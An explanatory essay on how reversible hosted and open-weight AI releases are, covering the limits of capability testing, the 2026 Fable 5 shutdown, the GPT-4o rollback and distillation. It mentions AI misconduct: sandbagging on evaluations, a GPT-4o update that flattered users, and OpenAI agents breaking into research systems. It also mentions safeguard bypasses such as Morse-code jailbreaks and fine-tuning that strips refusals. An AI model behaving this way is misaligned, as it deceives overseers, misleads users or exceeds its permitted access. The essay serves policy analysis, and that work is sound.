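# Irreversible AI releases and the cost of missing a dangerous capability

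## The argument and the terms it uses

AI developers release their models in two broad ways. Some keep a model on computers they control and let people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the model's files for anyone to download, run and alter. The choice affects price, privacy and research, as well as what a developer can do if it learns after release that the model has a dangerous ability that testing missed.

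Suppose the ability is writing working attacks on hospital software. A developer that hosts the model can add a filter, retrain the model, limit it to customers it has checked, or switch it off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that last step for the company's two newest models. A developer that published the model's files can take down its own download page, post a corrected version and ask people to use it. But the copies on other people's machines will keep working, and there may be many of them. The model card of *GLM-5.3*, from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

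Some researchers and developers conclude that a developer should want stronger evidence of safety before it publishes a model than before it hosts one. This conclusion depends on separate claims about how tests fail and what other models people can already get, not just on ordinary caution about permanent decisions. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

### Weights, and the ways of releasing them

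A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, the weights. The program combines the weights with the user's text to compute a reply. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments over an enormous body of data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts, says this costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The result is a set of files that costs almost nothing to copy.

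Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can teach it a minority language or the conventions of legal drafting. It can also remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs or checks on who holds an account, sit outside the model and are not included in the released files. Others are in the weights, chiefly a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo that training.

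Most developers that publish a model's weights keep back the training data and much of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Downloadable models are therefore usually not "open source", though people often call them that, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary*. The weights are the part that matters for what a developer can take back.

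Between a model that no outsider can touch and one that anybody can download lie several intermediate arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the plain choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. Four deployment modes cover most cases:

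| Deployment mode | What users get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Use of the model through an app or API | Change the model, add filters, watch for abuse, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Restricted to vetted users | The same, for people or organisations that the developer has checked | All of the above, and decide who gets in |
| Staged | Access for a few users first and for more later | Pause or stop at each step, until a step that publishes the weights |
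| Open weights | The files themselves, to run and modify anywhere | Publish new versions and warnings, take down its own download page |

A developer can use two modes at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model that the company offered to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small group of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer. A developer can also use modes in sequence. In a staged release that Tse and colleagues cite as an example, security firms got access first, then API users, and the weights were released last. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because a developer can monitor, filter or stop a model only when it runs on machines the developer controls.

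### What a test for a dangerous capability can find

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as building working cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing method, notes that whether harm occurs also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the output.

Developers often set a level of concern before testing whether a model reaches it. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for instance, one way for a model to count as "Critical" is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real systems without human help. After several days of internal tests, the company announced that the results were too strong to rule out this level for Astra, a model it had yet to release. As is typical of such verdicts,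 OpenAI did not say that Astra had the ability.

Zhang describes three main methods for reaching such verdicts. Testers run the model through automated tasks, experts try to get harmful help from it, and researchers run uplift trials that compare what people achieve with and without the model. Some tests also measure propensity, which is how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. For deliberate misuse of open weights, capability matters more than propensity because a user can train away a model's tendency to refuse.

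All of these methods depend on elicitation, the effort to get the most out of a model. A tester who asks a question once and gets a poor answer has learned little, because an attacker may rephrase the question a hundred times, connect the model to a web browser and a code editor, or fine-tune it on textbooks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy, which lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage" as ways to avoid underestimating a model. The assessors gave the policy only partial credit because the company had not shown that its own elicitation would match that of the people it was worried about.

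Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, cites work by the testing organisation METR on certain semi-autonomous tasks. Better elicitation changed the results on these tasks much more than switching model versions did. The paper concludes that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation used is only a claim about one test set-up.

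A poor score does not show that an ability is absent, mainly because the model might succeed under other conditions, such as with a different prompt or different tools. If it completes a dangerous task even once, the tester knows it can. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it common knowledge in the field that tests put a lower bound on ability but not an upper bound.

Poor elicitation is only one explanation for a misleading failure. The testers may never have tried the input that matters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that provided bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. In that case the ability was present all along and the safeguard failed, but gaps in test coverage can hide abilities in the same way. A model may also do worse in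 a test than it does elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Mahran proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect perfect sandbagging, because a more able model can give exactly the answers that a weaker one would. Finally, somebody may add to the ability after the test. With open weights, anyone with the skill and the computers can do so, which is why Tse and colleagues want developers to test the most that a well-resourced user could draw out of the weights, rather than the model as it ships.

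According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), limits on testing create uncertainty about what a model with a poor score can do, but they do not prove that it has a hidden dangerous capability.

### Missed capabilities and false alarms

A developer who has to decide on a release from uncertain tests can make two kinds of error. The first is a missed capability, or false negative, in which the developer releases a model with a dangerous capability that the tests did not find. This includes abilities that a user can readily add, for instance by cheap fine-tuning. The second is a false alarm, or false positive, in which the developer wrongly judges a model dangerous and withholds or restricts it. The people harmed by a false alarm are easy to overlook because they are only would-be users, such as a university group that needed the weights for its research or a clinic that is not allowed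 to send patient data to an outside server.

Developers can misjudge their own models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. OpenAI learned this when its AI agents broke into its research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing models. Outside testers can catch what a developer overlooks, but their results may come after a model's release. Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, completed its assessment on July 8.

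With a given set of tests, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it treats weaker signs as grounds for concern, it will miss fewer dangerous capabilities but raise more false alarms. Anthropic openly made this trade with the filters on Fable 5, setting them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Better tests can reduce both errors, but they take time and money. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Early action may lock in useless or harmful rules, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

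### The argument in six steps

The argument for treating open release more strictly starts from the claim that missing a dangerous capability does more harm when the weights are public. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues give the standard statement of this: "Open-weight model releases are irreversible." Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but motivated people can still find the files elsewhere or keep their own. Nor can the developer make anyone install a fix.

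2. Tests before release miss some dangerous capabilities. The Singapore Consensus says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

3. A missed capability therefore does harm for longer under open release. The quantity at issue is the exposure window, the time from release until the capability no longer adds to harm. A provider that notices the problem in a hosted model can try to close the window itself. With open weights the window closes when the world around the model changes, for example because software makers have repaired the flaws that the model was able to exploit.

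4. Waiting teaches enough to be worth its cost. A developer that hosts a model today can publish the weights next year, and a developer that publishes today cannot reverse the order. Economists use the term option value for the worth of keeping such a choice open while one learns more. The value comes from information that might change the decision, and against it stands everything that users lose by not having the weights in the meantime.

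5. Holding back one model changes who has the capability. Here the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. It is small if would-be attackers have a substitute, meaning another model or tool that gives them about the same ability.

6. So open release needs a higher evidence bar: a developer should have stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it offers the same model as a hosted service.

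Versions of this reasoning are several years old. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Seger and colleagues advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems in 2023 and proposed staged or gated access instead. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only if there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Tse and colleagues, who developed their framework with Z.ai, which itself publishes weights, also want more conservative triggers for open models.

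Tse and colleagues' recommendation differs slightly from the one in step 6. They would lower the capability threshold, the point at which a model has too much ability, for open models because a wider range of people can use and modify them unmonitored. An evidence bar sets how sure a developer must be that a model falls below that threshold. A developer could raise only the evidence bar, by bringing in outside testers or by trying to fine-tune the model for harm before anyone else does. It would still release the weights of a model that passed.

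Someone can also accept some of the premises and reject others. A person who expects an equally able open model to appear within weeks, whatever any one developer does, can agree that releases are irreversible and tests are imperfect and still see little point in a higher bar, because attackers would soon have the capability anyway. Someone else may doubt that a few more months of hosting would reveal anything new, in which case the delay keeps the weights from users without improving safety. A person who accepts all five premises still has to decide how much higher the bar should be, which depends on how much harm a missed capability would do and how much good the open weights would do.

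## Irreversible release and irreversible harm are different things

A release is irreversible when whoever released the model can no longer end access to it, as happens once other people have downloaded published weights. Harm is irreversible when nothing can make up for the loss. Whether an irreversible release leads to irreversible harm depends on what the model can do, who uses it and how well the people at risk can protect themselves.

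"Making good" a harm needs a standard, because in a literal sense nobody can undo anything. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that even an afternoon of tennis uses up time that never comes back. A more useful standard is the cost of restoring the earlier state, which puts harms on a scale. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, uses "irreparable" for losses at the far end, which no remedy can reverse or for which the available remedies are inadequate. By this standard, a bank can make good a theft by refunding the money, but a court cannot make good a death by awarding damages to the family.

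A permanent loss need not be serious. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which hardly anyone would take special precautions to keep. Conversely, an attack that closed a country's ports for a week could cost billions, yet money and work could repair the damage. The argument about open release is mainly about harms that are both large and permanent.

### Four combinations

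Either kind of release can lead to either kind of harm.

| | Harm that people can make good | Harm that nobody can make good |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | It gives wrong tax advice until the provider corrects it | It helps one user make a pathogen before the provider shuts it off |
| Open weights | They produce spam | They help people make weapons |

The mildest case is a hosted model that gets a tax filing deadline wrong, because the provider can correct the model for every user at once and compensate anyone who paid a penalty. If the wrong advice were about a drug dose, someone might die before the correction, and the provider's control over the model would not help that person.

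The release of open weights is permanent, and people can use them to write spam for as long as anyone keeps a copy. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, names phishing and other ways of tricking people as perhaps the most significant cyber risk that open weights would add in the near term. Some victims of fraud never get their savings back, and total losses can be large. But most of the harm is not permanent, because mail filters and bank refunds limit the damage, and a better filter works on later messages whichever model wrote them.

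Suppose a user gets a hosted model to explain the hardest steps in growing a dangerous virus. The provider notices the next day, closes the account and withdraws the model, but the user has already saved the answers, and the virus can spread without the model. Hosting therefore does not protect against a single catastrophic use that the provider fails to prevent. A filter might have blocked the request, or an account check might have kept the user out. Withdrawing the model early can also help if the user still needs advice when the laboratory work goes wrong, but once the user has everything they need, it only stops other people from getting the same help.

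Much of the expected harm from open-weight models can come from one event. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives a very uncertain estimate of the harm from open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs with biological weapons. It estimates that they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if such models were available only behind good safeguards. The essay puts deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million, so the estimate corresponds to one extra pandemic of that size every 300 years, with no disaster in most years.

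The essay does not treat hosted models as safe either. At the time, OpenAI was hosting o3 without strong safeguards against this kind of misuse, and the essay gives a roughly 35% chance that o3, with good elicitation, exceeded the danger threshold in OpenAI's own policy.

When open weights give the same help with weapons, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. After a first attack has exposed the ability, a second group can start work with its own copy. The argument for a higher evidence bar depends on this combination of irreversible release and irreversible harm, because every successful attack causes a permanent loss and the developer cannot stop later attempts. The hosted pathogen case could be just as deadly, but it is a reason to test every model strictly before release, hosted or open. Spam justifies at most a little extra caution about publishing weights, and the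 tax case justifies none.

Even when a model could help someone build weapons, being able to withdraw it helps only if there is still harm to prevent. It helps a lot if a researcher discovers the capability before an attacker does, or if attacks come one at a time. If the first use were an irreversible catastrophe, withdrawal would come too late, and hosting the model would help only through filters and account checks.

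Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that is neutral on open models, makes a case for waiting until a first small disaster. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent: the median death toll in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. The post argues that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will clamp down after the first few deaths. A clampdown could block the release of stronger models but could not withdraw those already public. The plan therefore works only if the public models are still fairly weak, and a developer that has missed a capability does not know whether they are. The post also concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

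### Degrees of reversibility

A developer that regrets a release can try to stop new users from getting access, end all access or undo the effects, and these differ greatly in difficulty.

Ending new access is easy. A provider can stop taking new customers, or a developer can delete its download page and ask hosting sites to delete theirs. A takedown stops many casual misusers, but it also keeps out honest users, who are more likely than misusers to respect it.

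A provider can end all access to a hosted model with one decision, unless someone has stolen the weights or trained a copy on the model's answers. The provider would lose revenue, and products that customers built on the model would break. With open weights, every holder would have to delete the file, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone at more than 3 million a month. Deleting the original file would still leave modified copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how people compress models, merge them with others and upload the results, often without the developer's knowledge. A government that wanted every copy gone would have to search private computers around the world, and a single missed copy could start the spread again.

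People who download a model may still be unable to use it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. But a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, so less skilled users don't have to do that themselves.

Undoing the effects takes about the same work whether the model was hosted or open. A hospital restoring its files from a backup does the same work whichever model helped the attacker, and a death can't be undone in either case. Tse and colleagues say that if a developer realises after publication that a model's risks are unacceptable, only "ecosystem-level responses" remain, meaning changes to the world around the model.

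### The file and the danger

A file of weights does not degrade with time, but the danger it poses can shrink or grow because that danger depends on things outside the file. Tse and colleagues compare society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm with the model's abilities, the setting in which people use it and the people who might misuse it. The same weights can therefore be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another.

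The danger is most likely to fade in software, because an attack that relies on a particular flaw fails against any machine with the fix installed. AI also helps find the flaws that need fixing. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026, a record according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

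A security fix protects users only once it is installed, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments that the research group Epoch AI ran with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3. Epoch AI gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Working on its own, with about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the visitor loaded a web page. The method worked against six recent versions of Firefox.

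Firefox users eventually get the fix, but owners of factory equipment and other industrial systems may wait much longer. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that people were finding flaws faster than they could patch them, especially in these systems. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious flaws known as "Black October", Lambert (2026) expects the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The ability to find flaws also remains useful after any one flaw is fixed, because programmers keep writing new code. So some cyber abilities become less dangerous over time, but only as fast as the slowest systems are patched.

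A method for growing a virus that works today will still work in ten years, because the human body can't be patched overnight like software. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, expects some of today's capabilities, especially biological ones, to be just as deadly in 2035. The danger may even increase. According to the 2025 essay on bioweapons, researchers will probably design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge will become public, so an amateur with an old model could try to make one of those instead.

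This does not make biological danger permanent. Companies that synthesise DNA could screen orders and check who their customers are. The same essay suggests that serious screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from models that can help with advanced weapons research. Far better biological defences might one day remove the rest, but somebody would have to build and pay for both the screening and the defences.

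### Do better models make old weights harmless?

People often respond to worries about permanence by saying that models go out of date quickly, so weights that look alarming today will matter little in two years, when everyone uses something better. The pace of progress gives this argument some support. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

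The strongest version of the claim is that defenders can prepare before open models catch up with hosted ones. Astral Codex Ten puts the best hosted models about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects that lead to last. If the hosted models are under control, their developers can warn of what is coming, and defenders will have better tools than anyone who relies on downloaded weights. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* likewise argues that a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a hosted model's abilities is a good balance between safety and openness.

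However, a model keeps its capabilities after newer ones overtake it. An old chess program loses to a new one but still beats the people it used to beat. Whether progress elsewhere makes an old model harmless depends on the target. An attacker with old weights will often fail against a defender who has used a newer model to find and fix the same flaws, but is as likely to succeed as before against a target that has not improved, such as an unpatched pump controller or a person without immunity.

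The Firefox experiments test the claim that open weights are harmless once better models exist. If that were true, most open-weight models would be harmless on release, because hosted models are usually already ahead of them. Mozilla had even used a powerful hosted model to find flaws in Firefox, but GLM 5.3 still got through Firefox's defenses because Mozilla's better tools had not yet changed the software on users' computers.

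A model can fall behind newer ones in general ability and still keep all of its relevant knowledge of biology. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on practical questions about biological risk. Newer models have since overtaken both, but gpt-oss-120b can still give the same answers as on the day of its release. OpenAI also reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. The model therefore hasn't been shown to be dangerous, but one above the threshold would have kept its knowledge in the same way.

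Released weights can also become more useful to an attacker over time, because people can train them further or connect them to better tools. The developer can't update the safeguards in those copies. Mcmurchie found it easy to get old models to ignore their safety training and expects the same to be true of today's best models within years. A provider can retire an old hosted model when its safeguards stop working, but released weights stay in circulation.

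## How reversible a hosted model is in practice

A provider that finds a missed capability in a hosted model has several options short of switching the model off. Each one stops some kinds of harm but not others.

| Lever | What it can undo | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| New or stricter filter | A particular kind of help, for every user | The ability itself, and any requests that slip past the filter |
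| Return to an earlier version | A fault that the new version introduced | Any fault that the earlier version shares |
| Rate limit (a cap on requests per account) | Bulk use, such as thousands of attempts at an attack | A few damaging answers, or heavy use spread over many accounts |
| Account ban | One account's access | The same person with a new account |
| Identity check | Anonymous access | Misuse by people who pass the check, or who buy access from someone who did |
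| Full withdrawal | All further use of the provider's service | Answers that users already have, and copies outside the provider's control |

Filters are the most flexible of these because a provider can loosen them as well as tighten them. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and replies. When one flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its assessments showed that the model could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained filter, introduced two months later, cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A developer that publishes weights can't start with a strict filter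 and loosen it later, because users can run the model without the filter.

Bans and identity checks depend on how well the provider can tell people apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that open a new account whenever Anthropic bans an old one. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A large, known customer is easier to cut off. Shortly before the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic ended a global telecom company's access to its Mythos model. The White House said the customer had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the two sides disagree about whether Anthropic acted before or after officials threatened it with export controls.

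Providers can use these controls more precisely if they can review what users did. For this reason, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, though it says the policy has reduced customer goodwill.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models completely, three days after launching them and against its own judgement.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on June 9. US and British government testers, outside organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

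Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took concerns about the model to senior officials on Thursday, June 11 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived, though the two sides had already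 spent hours arguing about whether to pull the model.

Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same evening. It said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, and named eight of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

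David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Dawn reported, from a copy of the order seen by Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

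The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic named weaker models that could do everything in the Amazon report, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Kessler gave the committee no findings from the government's evaluation. However, Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. If Anthropic was right, the shutdown was largely a false alarm. Still, officials could hardly have established within a day how much the bypass could unlock, and because the model was hosted, they could shut it down first and investigate afterwards.

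The investigation and repair took a little over two weeks. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks, according to DW. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1.

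Part of the trouble was that the company and the government had no shared measure of how severe a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it covers, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A provider with such a scale might respond to a minor bypass with a filter and reserve full withdrawal for a severe one.

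### OpenAI's two reversals over GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI voluntarily withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25. The update flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the company's launch tests specifically tracked this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

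The problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted less than a week. OpenAI had a working older version to restore, but a rollback would not help a provider whose earlier models had the same fault.

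That August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from consumer ChatGPT accounts without a notice period (Willison, 2025). Users protested, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded, but more slowly. The company gave two weeks' notice and removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) reported that some users fought this decision too. Business customers could keep using the model in their custom chatbots until April 3, and the February change did not affect API access.

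OpenAI might well have refused to restore GPT-4o in August, despite users' protests, if the model had been able to help people build weapons. But a missed capability is often only suspected at first. A provider that withdrew a popular model on weak evidence would face similar protests and have a weaker justification.

### Why providers hesitate

Customers come to depend on a model quickly. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic shut it off, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can switch it off. According to Nolan, the shutdown revived calls in Europe for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under a country's own control. One way to get that control is to run open weights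 on local machines. A provider or government that shuts off hosted models too readily may therefore drive customers towards open models, which it can't shut off.

Withdrawing a model can also reduce the provider's revenue and investors' confidence. Anthropic had confidentially filed to list its shares that month, after a funding round that valued the company at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, noted that the order could make investors less enthusiastic. A provider in that position has a financial reason to judge a bypass minor, even if that judgement is correct.

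Withdrawing a hosted model takes more work when other companies resell it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models on their own cloud platforms, so a full withdrawal has to cover those platforms too. Restoring a model also takes coordination. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on July 1, it could promise only to re-enable it on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

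Some government customers refuse to let a provider switch off a model they use without their approval. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, the same month as the Fable 5 order, directs US defence and intelligence agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this central demand as no "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies may grant waivers of up to a year.

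The memorandum's rule is meant to prevent a supplier from cutting off soldiers in the middle of an operation, but it also covers safety repairs. A provider that discovered a dangerous capability it had missed would need the government's approval before changing or withdrawing the model in these agencies. The agencies choose their own staff, so misuse by a stranger is less likely there than on a public service. A fault in the model's behaviour would be a greater worry, since the provider could not correct it without approval.

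### What withdrawal cannot reach

When Anthropic shut off Fable 5, foreign users lost it at once because they had never had its weights. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that hosted models give users abroad access to a capability while the weights stay on servers in the United States. Withdrawing a model doesn't affect anything that has already left those servers, including answers that users have saved.

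A thief who copied the weights could keep running the model after a withdrawal, just as someone who had downloaded an open model could. The main difference is how many people get the weights, since anyone can download published ones, while a spy agency might keep stolen ones to itself for years. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported from one unnamed source that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The shutdown would have ended the group's access if it had been using the hosted model, but not if it had copied the weights. NSPM-11 tells agencies to help willing AI companies with measures such as vetting staff and securing data centres, both of which make theft harder.

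A rival can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The disputed cases involve companies that collect a competitor's answers on a large scale, against the competitor's terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The collectors mainly targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and software tool use. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's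 Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed the general charge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names these four companies as well as StepFun and Z.ai, and dates the activity to at least late 2024. The agencies say DeepSeek used distillation to train its V3 and R1 models, which came out around the start of 2025, and that Alibaba used it to improve its Qwen models. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

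These accusations come from competitors and from a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Millions of exchanges show that somebody was collecting answers in bulk, but not how much those answers improved the resulting models.

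Rivals can begin collecting a model's answers very soon after its release. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At that pace, a rival could have started collecting answers from Fable 5 well before the shutdown. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but by then MiniMax already had many of the answers. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct collection.

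Distillation usually copies only part of a model's ability. If a filter blocks questions about weapons, a rival cannot train on the answers. But general coding skill can pass to the new model, and an attacker can use it to find flaws in software. Anthropic expects distilled models to lack the original's safeguards. Some of the companies accused of distillation also publish weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Part of a hosted model's ability can therefore end up in a model that nobody can withdraw, even if the original developer never published its weights.

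How much protection withdrawal still gives depends on the attacker. A fraudster or an amateur who relies on a hosted model loses it within hours of a withdrawal, and is unlikely to have the thousands of accounts and the computing power needed to distil a replacement. A well-funded AI company or an intelligence service may keep much of what it has taken from the model. Withdrawal can therefore reduce access to a missed capability from millions of people to a few organisations, unless one of them publishes it or another model already offers the same help. This is a substantial advantage over open release if the company hosting the model, or a government, is willing to act while there is still harm to prevent.

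## How long a missed capability stays usable

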